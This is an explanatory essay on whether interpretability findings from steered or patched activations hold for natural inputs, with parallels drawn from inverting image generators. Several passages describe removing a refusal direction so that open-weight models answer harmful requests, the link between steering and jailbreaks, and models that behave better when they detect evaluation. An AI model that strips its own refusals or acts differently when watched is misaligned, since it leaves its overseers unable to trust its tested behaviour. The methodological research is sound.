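# Confirming interpretability findings with natural inputs that reproduce the internal state

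## Synthetic activations and the claims made with them

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Those who study language models can read and change any number the network computes. Many of their findings come from overwriting part of the network's internal state, letting the computation continue, and comparing the output with what the model produces without the change. But the new state may be one that no text would ever produce, and then it is unclear what the result shows about the model in ordinary use.

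### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a form that suits interpretability work. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on every position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector at a given position equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum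 into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position, which together are called its site. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It depends on all the text up to that position, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. An activation is natural if the unmodified model computes it from some input, and synthetic if a researcher has written it in or altered it. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so a change at a single site can alter everything the later layers compute.

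### How researchers make synthetic activations

The simplest method is steering: the researcher picks a vector and adds it to the activations as the model runs, or takes it out of them. The idea behind this is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that moving an activation along the right direction gives the model more or less of the concept. Most steering vectors are differences of means. The researcher collects two sets of prompts, say harmful requests ($D_+$) and harmless ones ($D_-$), records the activation $a(x)$ at a chosen site for every prompt $x$, and subtracts one average from the other:

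$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x)$$

Whatever the two sets have in common roughly cancels, and $v$ points from the typical harmless activation towards the typical harmful one. To push the model that way, the researcher replaces each activation $a$ with $a + \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ sets the strength. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, give this as the usual form, with the same vector added at every token position. Removing a direction takes a different formula. If $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one, then

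$$a' = a - (\hat v \cdot a)\,\hat v$$

has no component along $v$ at all, however much $a$ had before. With $\hat v = (1, 0)$, for instance, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves activations from the Louvre prompt, uses them to overwrite some of the activations in a run of the Colosseum prompt, and checks how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large change marks a place where the model handles the landmark. Copying activations from a prompt that shows a behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while copying in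 the other direction tests whether the overwritten activations were necessary. The results can differ when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back but overwriting only one changes nothing.

The values in a patch come from a real input, but patching can leave the model with Louvre values at one site and Colosseum values elsewhere, and there may be no text that produces both. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of patching method could change the interpretability result. They also found tentative evidence that some methods push the model outside its normal range of behaviour, and suspected that this makes the resulting claims unreliable.

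Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is a kind of patching for quantities that a network spreads over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, begin with a hypothesis about some intermediate quantity that the network computes. They rotate the activation into new coordinates, swap a few of those coordinates for the values from another input, and rotate back. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the operation as

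$$\hat h = A^{-1}\big((I - D)\,A(h_{\text{trg}}) + D\,A(h_{\text{src}})\big)$$

Here $A$ is the change of coordinates, $D$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the coordinates to swap, $I$ is the identity matrix, $h_{\text{src}}$ is the activation that supplies the new values and $h_{\text{trg}}$ is the one that receives them. Optimisation adjusts $A$ until the swaps make the network output what the hypothesis predicts. In one of Geiger and colleagues' test networks, the task was to judge whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false, and DAS found coordinates for the two comparisons that gave the predicted output in 100% of swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, by also learning how many coordinates to swap. The basic objective scores only the output and has no term for whether $\hat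 h$ resembles anything the network computes on its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few recognisable ingredients, which they call features. Its encoder converts an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

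where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises the error between $x$ and $\hat x$ and also the total strength of the features, which keeps the list sparse. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. As much as a third of the variance could therefore be missing, and a researcher who runs the model on $\hat x$ in place of $x$ is already working with a synthetic activation.

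Feature boosting departs further from the original. Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum value, and the model described itself as the bridge. When they held a feature for programming errors at three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. Grant and colleagues point out that other experiments have used factors of up to fifteen.

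### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what researchers conclude from such steering experiments. It examines the internal mechanism by which chat models decline harmful requests, as developers train them to do. The study covered 13 open-weight chat models (models that anyone can download and modify) with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed difference-of-means vectors between harmful and harmless instructions at many sites. They kept the one vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other effect on the model.

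They then removed this direction at every layer and token position while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions, and the models largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that current safety training is brittle and that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that it lies on the causal path from the request to the refusal. But they wrote that the direction's meaning "remains unclear".

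*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) still extracts refusal directions in the same way, to study languages with little training data. Later findings have complicated the account of refusal, though. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found infinite families of directions that can all control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a prompt has suppressed the refusal.

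### Four claims from one experiment

A result like this can serve as evidence for quite different statements:

- The effect claim: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- The mechanism claim: the unmodified model normally uses this direction to determine whether it refuses.
- The prompt claim: some prompt could make the unmodified model behave in the same way.
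- The deployment claim: the model in actual use would behave in this way under conditions that nobody has tested yet.

Arditi and colleagues ran the altered model and observed the effect directly. Their effect claim is about that model, so a natural input that produced the same activations would add nothing to it. The usual experimental questions still apply, such as whether the scoring really detects refusals. The claim also applies only to the kind of prompt used, a limit that Heimersheim and Nanda stress for patching. For some purposes, the claim is enough. A person who downloads an open-weight model can remove the direction themselves, and the experiment is sufficient evidence of that risk.

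Claiming a mechanism means inferring how the unaltered model works from how the altered model behaves. The refusal result supports this inference better than a bare demonstration of control would, because the vector came from natural activations, which do differ along it between harmful and harmless requests, and because the effect ran in both directions. Even so, the researchers selected the vector for its effect when they intervened with it, which doesn't show what the model does without intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that an intervention supports the claim that changing the activation at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that this is the refusal mechanism. They call a steering vector a "control handle", which may mix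 several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally take.

A synthetic vector may also be one of many that work equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along any refusal-related direction increases refusal in much the same way. If different directions produce similar output, researchers cannot tell from the output which of them the model relies on. Grant and colleagues add that a synthetic activation can switch on hidden pathways, which are routes through the network that stay inactive on natural inputs.

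Claims about mechanism are still common. Templeton and colleagues called their boosting results "compelling evidence" that the model uses the features in the way their labels suggest, but conceded that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure is better read as a measure of ambiguity than as an error rate, since it depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal language. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a young field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

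The prompt claim matters for people who can interact with a model only through text. Mishra and colleagues object to treating a model that is easy to steer as one that is easy to jailbreak, meaning that a suitable prompt can bypass its safety training. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by external stimulation, without using natural motor control. They also prove, under assumptions they regard as realistic, that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. But the prompt claim is about behaviour, and a prompt might produce the same harmful answer through a quite different internal state. The claim would then be true, but the steering experiment would still not have been evidence for it. Mishra and colleagues want evaluations to report what someone can make a model do with access to its internals separately from what someone can make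 it do with text.

The deployment claim comes up in safety testing, because models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and behave better than they otherwise would. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints, which are optional annotations in code, more often during evaluation than in deployment. They then steered it with a vector taken from the model before this extra training. Steering made the model behave under evaluation as it would in deployment, and they suggested that evaluators could use this method to make safety tests more reliable. They could check the result because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, but evaluators of a commercial model do not have that check. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Hua recounts that Anthropic researchers steered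 Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of evaluation, and that this sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. The increase alone does not show whether the ordinary tests had concealed how the model would act in use or the steering had disturbed the model in some other way.

The proposal would require researchers who base a mechanism, prompt or deployment claim on a synthetic activation to confirm the claim with a reproducing input. A reproducing input is one on which the unmodified model computes the same activation, exactly or within a stated distance. Without one, researchers could report nothing stronger than the effect claim.

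## What it means for an input to reproduce an internal state

Suppose a researcher steers a model and records the resulting activation $t$ at some site. On another input $x$, the unmodified model computes the activation $h(x)$ at the same site. Whether $x$ reproduces $t$ depends on how closely $h(x)$ must match $t$, and researchers can choose among four standards.

### Four standards

The strictest criterion is an exact match, $h(x) = t$, in which every number in the two vectors agrees. Mishra and colleagues use it when they ask whether a steered activation has a preimage, meaning an input that produces that activation. In practice, "exact" means equal up to rounding, because computers store activations with limited precision and the same prompt can give slightly different last digits on different hardware. Steered activations almost surely have no exact match, so requiring one would rule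 out practically every steering result. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

A near match requires only that $h(x)$ lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target:

$$d\big(h(x),\, t\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure. The statement means little until the researcher specifies the measure and the tolerance, since either choice can determine whether an input counts as reproducing the state.

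A functional match requires agreement only in the directions that later layers use. Grant and colleagues supply a suitable definition. Let $\psi$ stand for everything the model computes after the site, and let $X$ be a set of natural activations. The behavioural null-space contains the changes $v$ that make no difference to the result:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(a + v) = \psi(a) \text{ for every } a \in X\,\}$$

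If $h(x)$ is in $X$ and the difference $t - h(x)$ is in this null-space, the model's output is the same with either activation. In a real language model, almost every change affects the output at least slightly, so this standard also needs a tolerance, but on the output. The standard also covers only the computation as a whole. Grant and colleagues point out that a change with no effect on the output may still alter what an intermediate layer computes, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

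A behavioural match compares only outputs, not activations. "The same output" may mean the same next-token probabilities, the same answer, or merely compliance instead of refusal. Mishra and colleagues showed that outputs can match in this last sense while internal states differ widely. They placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model complied, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Such an input supports the prompt claim, but it is not a reproducing input.

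The differences are easier to see in a model whose activations have only two numbers. Suppose its inputs produce four natural activations, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its output depends only on the first number. Steering moves (0, 0) to (1, 2). The table compares each natural activation with this target by L2 (straight-line) distance and by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way.

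| Natural activation | L2 distance from (1, 2) | Cosine similarity | Same first number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.24 | undefined | no |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0.45 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.89 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 | yes |

No natural activation exactly matches the target, (1, 2). The nearest is (1, 1), which is a near match if the tolerance is at least 1. It is also a functional match, because its first number equals the target's and the output ignores the second. (1, 0) is a functional match for the same reason, but it is further from the target than (0, 1), which gives the wrong output. A researcher using a tolerance of 1.5 would therefore accept (0, 1) and reject (1, 0).

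Functional and behavioural matches coincide here only because the first number can be recovered exactly from the output. If the output depended only on whether that number was above 0.5, steering to (0.7, 2) would give the same output as (1, 1), even though no natural activation has 0.7 as its first number.

### Which sites have to match

The toy model has one site, but a real run has thousands, and steering usually changes many of them. An input that matches the steered run only at the last token can still produce a different output, because later layers at that position also attend to earlier positions.

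In activation patching, a match at one site can mean little. If a full activation is copied from the Louvre prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt, the Louvre prompt reproduces that activation exactly, but there may be no text that produces it together with the Colosseum values at all the other sites. A useful standard for patching therefore has to cover the patched and unpatched sites together.

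If an input has the same length as the original and reproduces its activations at every position of one layer, the layers above will compute the same values and predict the same next token. The two runs may diverge after that token, because the layers below have processed different texts and those differences affect the next position when the model continues writing. Mishra and colleagues prove that even a steering vector chosen to make two activations equal at one position almost surely fails to keep them equal at the next.

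The fairest place to compare a candidate input with the steered run is the layer where the researcher intervened. Requiring a match in earlier layers makes no sense, because there the steered run still contains the ordinary activations of the original prompt, which does not produce the shift that steering added. Comparing only much later layers makes a match too easy. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a study of whether language models can notice vectors injected into their activations, reports that the disturbed and undisturbed activations become more alike again over the following layers, and that the component along the injected vector shrinks exponentially. A candidate input may therefore look close to the steered run several layers later simply because the effect of steering has faded.

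### Which distance, and which inputs

L2 distance and cosine similarity can disagree. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 2.83 apart. One argument for cosine similarity is that most current transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each attention or MLP part processes it, so these parts respond mainly to its direction. But length still matters, because each part adds its result to the original, unscaled vector, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, noticed that in models that normalise this way, the update to a very long activation approaches a constant. Grant and colleagues used both measures when they trained interventions to stay near natural activations,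 penalising L2 distance and rewarding cosine similarity.

Neither measure captures how the difference affects the rest of the model's computation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) cites Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing an activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same L2 distance from the original. Two candidates equally far from a target may therefore differ greatly in how well they reproduce it.

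The researcher also has to decide which inputs to allow. A search over all token strings may return gibberish, which is acceptable evidence for a prompt claim because an attacker can paste gibberish into a chat window. It is poor evidence for a mechanism claim about how the model handles ordinary language, because the model may process gibberish as abnormally as it processes a steered activation. A mechanism claim like this calls for fluent text, and researchers can measure fluency by the probability that a language model assigns to the text. For a deployment claim, the input should also resemble what the model receives in use, since a fluent prompt may be one that nobody would send. Each restriction leaves fewer natural activations to choose from, so the best available match can only stay the same or get worse.

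### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance must at least be smaller than the change that steering made. Otherwise the original prompt will pass as a reproduction of its own steered state. In the toy example, steering moved the activation by 2.24, so a tolerance of 2.24 or more would admit (0, 0), whose output is wrong. The same problem occurs in language models. When Mishra and colleagues looked for the tokens whose activations came closest to the steered ones, they usually got the original prompt back, even under strong steering, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

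The spread of natural activations sets a second limit on the tolerance. Giglemiani and colleagues took activations near the input of GPT-2 small from random ten-token snippets of web text. The activations had a typical length of about 56, and the average distance between two of them was about 40. At that site, a tolerance of 40 would let roughly any snippet count as reproducing any other. Cosine similarity also needs a baseline, because two unrelated activations had an average similarity of 0.42 rather than zero, even after a constant vector was subtracted from both. Grant and colleagues compared the distance between altered and natural activations with a baseline, the distance between two sets of natural activations. The first distance was larger for mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and DAS.

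An average over unrelated texts is still a lenient standard. A better test would use texts that the researcher already considers equivalent for the claim, such as paraphrases of one harmful request, and check whether the candidate is as close to the target as the paraphrases are to each other.

The other way to set a tolerance is to measure how far an activation can move before the model's predictions change. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce after the first layer. They then wrote $A + \alpha(B - A)$ into the model, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They concluded that activation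 space contains stable regions with sharp boundaries. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, at least up to the seven billion parameters tested, though Gemma models were an exception.

If these regions are real, two activations in the same region are interchangeable for most purposes, and two on opposite sides of a boundary are not, however close they may be. But the regions don't have the same width in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured this by turning an activation $a$ towards a chosen direction without changing its length:

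$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \lVert a \rVert\, u$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one at right angles to $a$. The smallest angle at which the activation near the end of the network changes by more than a threshold is the plateau-breaking angle. They first tried a single threshold for all directions and had to give it up. The model's sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once. They also found that a direction standing for one concept, such as wealth or gender, generally broke the plateau sooner than a mixture of two. An error of a given size is therefore more serious when it falls on a concept that the model represents than when it is spread over several.

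This is strong evidence against using a single tolerance for all directions. A researcher with a candidate input can avoid the problem by repeating the procedure of Janiak and colleagues with $h(x)$ and $t$ as the endpoints. If the output stays flat between them, the candidate counts as a functional match at that site, whatever the distance. If the output jumps, the two activations lie in different regions. The researcher should check both ends closely, because Giglemiani and colleagues found less pronounced plateaus around synthetic activations than around natural ones, and the output may change quickly near $t$ while it is stable near $h(x)$. Even then, agreement at the site and in the output does not guarantee that the same mechanism produced both results.

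### Activations that only look natural

Often there is no candidate input to test. Researchers can instead check whether an altered activation is statistically natural, meaning that it looks like a typical natural activation. This requires a large sample of natural activations and some description of how they are distributed, but researchers don't have to search for a text that reproduces the altered activation.

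Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such a description, the Generative Latent Prior or GLP, on one billion activations. The activations came from the middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web pages. The GLP is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and it learns by removing noise. In training, the researchers mixed a natural activation $z_0$ with random noise $e$,

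$$z_s = (1 - s)\,z_0 + s\,e$$

where the noise level $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and trained the network to predict $e - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. By starting from pure noise and repeatedly stepping the opposite way, the trained network can generate new activations.

The same network can correct a steered activation. Luo and colleagues add the steering vector as usual, mix the result half and half with noise, and use the GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise destroys fine detail, which the network replaces with detail typical of natural activations. The coarser content remains, ideally including the steered concept. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the original.

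Nobody can judge a generated activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones by their Fréchet distance. This measure uses only the mean $\mu$ of each set and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the coordinates vary together. The usual formula is

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

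where $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the Llama model with one billion parameters, the largest GLP scored 0.53 and sparse-autoencoder reconstructions scored 1.99, although the reconstructions started from real activations and the GLP from pure noise. Two sets of real activations differed by 0.22 through sampling alone, so that is the floor. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama the advantage was smaller: 5.93 against 6.91, with a floor of 2.60. In another test on the larger model, the researchers replaced its activations with GLP-processed or autoencoder versions. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by about 0.05 with the GLP and 0.20 with the autoencoder.

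The correction also made steering work better. Luo and colleagues steered the larger Llama along 500 sparse-autoencoder features and had a language model judge how strongly each text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. With the correction, the texts expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. The same held when they steered a chat version of the model towards three personality traits, including "evil". This suggests that some of the damage from strong steering comes from the unnatural part of the activation rather than from the concept itself. But the corrected model did not necessarily write normally. Their published examples of the evil persona, with and without correction, come from settings that both scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency.

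The GLP treats each token's activation separately, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. Like a patched run, a corrected run may therefore contain activations that are each typical but that no single text could produce together.

A low Fréchet distance is weak evidence that activations are natural. The four natural activations in the toy example have their mean at (0.5, 0.5). A bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance is densest at exactly that point, yet no input produces it. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, which should do about as well as real ones on a Fréchet test. When they passed both kinds through the model's layers, natural activations tended to grow moderately in length, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer, a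 simple threshold on this growth separated the two almost perfectly, with scores between 0.965 and 0.997 for three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These vectors were much cruder than what the GLP generates, so the finding is evidence against the Fréchet distance as a test, not against the GLP.

A more targeted approach is to map the natural activations for one concept and steer only along the map. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Manifold steering moves activations along this curve, whereas ordinary steering moves them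 in a straight line across the inside of the loop.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the model's outputs along the two routes. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day of the week. Along the curve, it passed through the days in order. They then fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far each route's outputs strayed from it. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 on the straight line. Across four tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve (manifold steering) stayed closer by an average factor of 2.8. They also searched for activations that would produce natural-looking outputs. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line, though the match was looser for ages than for the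 other three tasks.

That is good evidence that natural activations and natural outputs go together for these concepts. It also suggests two alternatives to plain L2 distance, which Wurgaft and colleagues define formally. One counts a path as longer where it crosses regions with few natural activations, and the other measures a path's length by how much the output changes along it. But the concepts are simple, their order is known in advance, and the tests cover only the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) remain to be tested. A follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), removes one obstacle by learning the shape from activations without labels.

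Even a point on the curve may have no input that reproduces it. The fitted points are averages over several prompts, and the points between Tuesday and Wednesday do not correspond to any day. An ambiguous prompt might produce an activation there, but the fit does not show that such a prompt exists.

Statistical checks can still help rule out explanations for a steering effect. If the effect vanishes when the steered activation is moved back among natural activations, it may have depended on the unnatural part of the activation, although the correction may also have removed the concept. If the effect survives, it is less likely to be an artefact of a grossly abnormal state. These checks cannot show that a prompt reproduces the state, because they don't identify a prompt.

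An input that reproduces an internal state guarantees that all the activations in the run can occur together. It also shows under what circumstances they occur. A researcher can reword the text, remove parts of it or look for similar requests in real conversations, and see when the behaviour appears in the unmodified model. The state need not be typical. A bizarre string of tokens may put the model in a state far from nearly all natural activations, and a statistical check would then reject a state that a user can produce by typing.

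## Inverting image generators and image classifiers

Computer vision researchers have run searches of this kind for more than a decade, long enough to learn when they mislead. Many of these searches involve image generators, networks that turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. To invert a generator, a researcher starts from a given picture and looks for a code that produces it, just as the search for a reproducing input starts from a given internal state.

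### Three ways to find a code

Most of the early work used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images from randomly drawn codes, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs. A trained generator $G$ can make new faces, but it cannot find the code for an existing photograph. People wanted these codes so they could edit photographs. *GAN Inversion*, a survey by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), describes how moving a code in one direction changes a face's age and moving it in another adds a smile, much as a steering vector changes a language model's behaviour.

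If $t$ is the target photograph and $z$ the code, the problem is to find

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell\big(G(z),\, t\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how much the generated image differs from the photograph.

The most direct method is to optimise the code. The researcher starts from some code, generates an image, calculates how a small change in each number of the code would affect the loss, adjusts the code to reduce the loss, and repeats. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss although a better code exists elsewhere. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting code, and researchers may have to try many.

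An encoder avoids the repeated search. It is a second network, $E$, that learns to convert images into codes. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the total loss over many images $t_n$, while the generator stays fixed:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_n \ell\big(G(E_\theta(t_n)),\, t_n\big)$$

The trained encoder produces a code in a single pass, but its reconstructions are less faithful than those from optimisation, and a reconstructed face sometimes looks like a different person. Hybrid methods use the encoder's code as the starting point for optimisation.

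To judge the result, researchers compare the generated image with its target. Mean squared error compares the two pixel by pixel, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) relates that error to the largest possible pixel value. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, while LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce in an image classifier. The Fréchet inception distance uses the Fréchet distance to compare a classifier's activations for whole sets of images, so it measures how real generated images look as a group but not whether any of them matches its target. None of these measures evaluates the code itself, so researchers also test editability by changing the code and checking whether the image changes as intended.

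### A face generator that fits cars

*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) inverted StyleGAN, a generator trained on photographs of human faces. StyleGAN first converts its random code into another vector, $w$, of 512 numbers, and normally supplies this one vector to all 18 of its layers. Abdal and colleagues got no reasonable results when they searched for a single $w$, so they searched for a separate vector for each layer, which enlarged the code to 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The larger space, known as $W^+$, contains combinations of vectors that the generator never uses by itself, much as a patched run contains mixed activations that the model doesn't produce by itself.

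Their loss had two parts:

$$L(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{1}{N_j}\big\lVert F_j(G(w)) - F_j(t)\big\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\big\lVert G(w) - t\big\rVert^2$$

The first part compares activations $F_j$ at four layers of an image classifier, and the second compares pixels. $N_j$ and $N$ are the numbers of values compared. With the pixel part alone, faces lost detail, and cars and paintings drifted towards the average face.

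Abdal and colleagues tried 25 images of five kinds, running 5,000 optimisation steps for each. The face generator reproduced all five kinds recognisably, but it reproduced faces best. The table gives the average final loss and the distance of the code from the average face's code, where the search started.

| Images | Remaining loss ($\times 10^5$) | Distance from average face |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.67 |
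| Cats | 0.752 | 70.86 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.78 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.61 |

The reconstructed cars look right, but their codes are more than two and a half times as far from the average face's code as those of real faces. When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two faces, they got convincing faces in between. Blends of other images failed, and outlines of human faces appeared in blends between different kinds of image. They suspect that the early layers still produce something like a face, which the later layers cover up. If so, the generator had learned nothing about cars, and the search only found codes that override what it had learned about faces.

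The extra freedom does not explain the whole result. A code of 9,216 numbers is small next to the roughly three million values in the image, and the same search on a generator with random weights did not produce good fits. The fit must depend partly on general visual patterns that the generator had learned from faces. But a good fit that requires an unnatural code proves little about what a generator can normally do. Xia and colleagues report that codes in $W^+$ reproduce images more accurately but are harder to edit, and that later methods search $W^+$ for codes close to ordinary ones.

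Abdal and colleagues also inverted a reconstructed image again, which the generator can certainly produce, and repeated this seven times. The images slowly lost detail. A perfect search would have returned the same image every time, so some of the error comes from the search, not the generator.

### What a generator leaves out

This makes failures hard to interpret. If the search does not reproduce a photograph, there may be no code that produces it, or the search may have missed the right one. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had to tell these cases apart because they wanted to use failed inversions to discover what generators leave out.

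Before inverting any images, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes such as bed or curtain, to label 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images. They compared the area that each class covered and summarised the differences as a Fréchet distance. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an older generator called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, while two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57. Progressive GAN's images of bedrooms and churches contained too few people.

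To see what happened to individual objects, they wanted to invert Progressive GAN on photographs containing those objects. They first tested the standard methods on 100 images made by the generator, so each image had a code that would reproduce it exactly. Optimisation, an encoder and the combination of both all gave poor results. These methods had previously worked on a generator with five layers, but Progressive GAN had 15.

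Bau and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem. They separated the first few layers, $g_1$ to $g_n$, from the rest of the generator, $G_f$:

$$G(z) = G_f\big(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))\big)$$

They searched for an activation $r$ to feed into $G_f$ rather than a code to feed into $G$. $G_f$ can make every image that $G$ can, because the search can choose any activation that the early layers compute. So if no $r$ reproduces a photograph, no code does either. An encoder trained layer by layer supplied a first guess, and a penalty kept $r$ close to what the early layers might compute. The search was more than 99% accurate on the generator's own images.

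They drew conclusions from real photographs only after this. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared from the reconstructed church scenes. The generator filled the space as though they had not been there, rather than drawing them badly.

This is good evidence, though it assumes that a search method that works on generated images also works on photographs. The penalty on $r$ might also have prevented a fit that a less constrained search would have found. The area statistics reduce both concerns because they show the shortage of people without any search. But the argument can't establish that $G$ is able to generate a photograph. Even if $G_f$ reproduces the photograph, the early layers may never compute the activation that $G_f$ needed. Showing that $G$ can generate something requires finding an input code for the whole network that produces it.

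### Diffusion models

Interest in GANs has declined as diffusion models have improved, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Image Inversion* (2025). Like the GLP, an image diffusion model removes noise step by step, from pure noise, $x_T$, to a finished image, $x_0$. In a version called DDIM, nothing random happens after the start, so the initial noise serves as the latent code. Each step has the form

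$$x_{s-1} = m_s\,x_s + n_s\,\epsilon(x_s, s)$$

where $m_s$ and $n_s$ are fixed numbers and $\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in $x_s$. To invert the process, the researcher has to solve each equation for $x_s$, but the estimate itself depends on $x_s$. The standard method uses $\epsilon(x_{s-1}, s)$ instead, which introduces a small error at every step.

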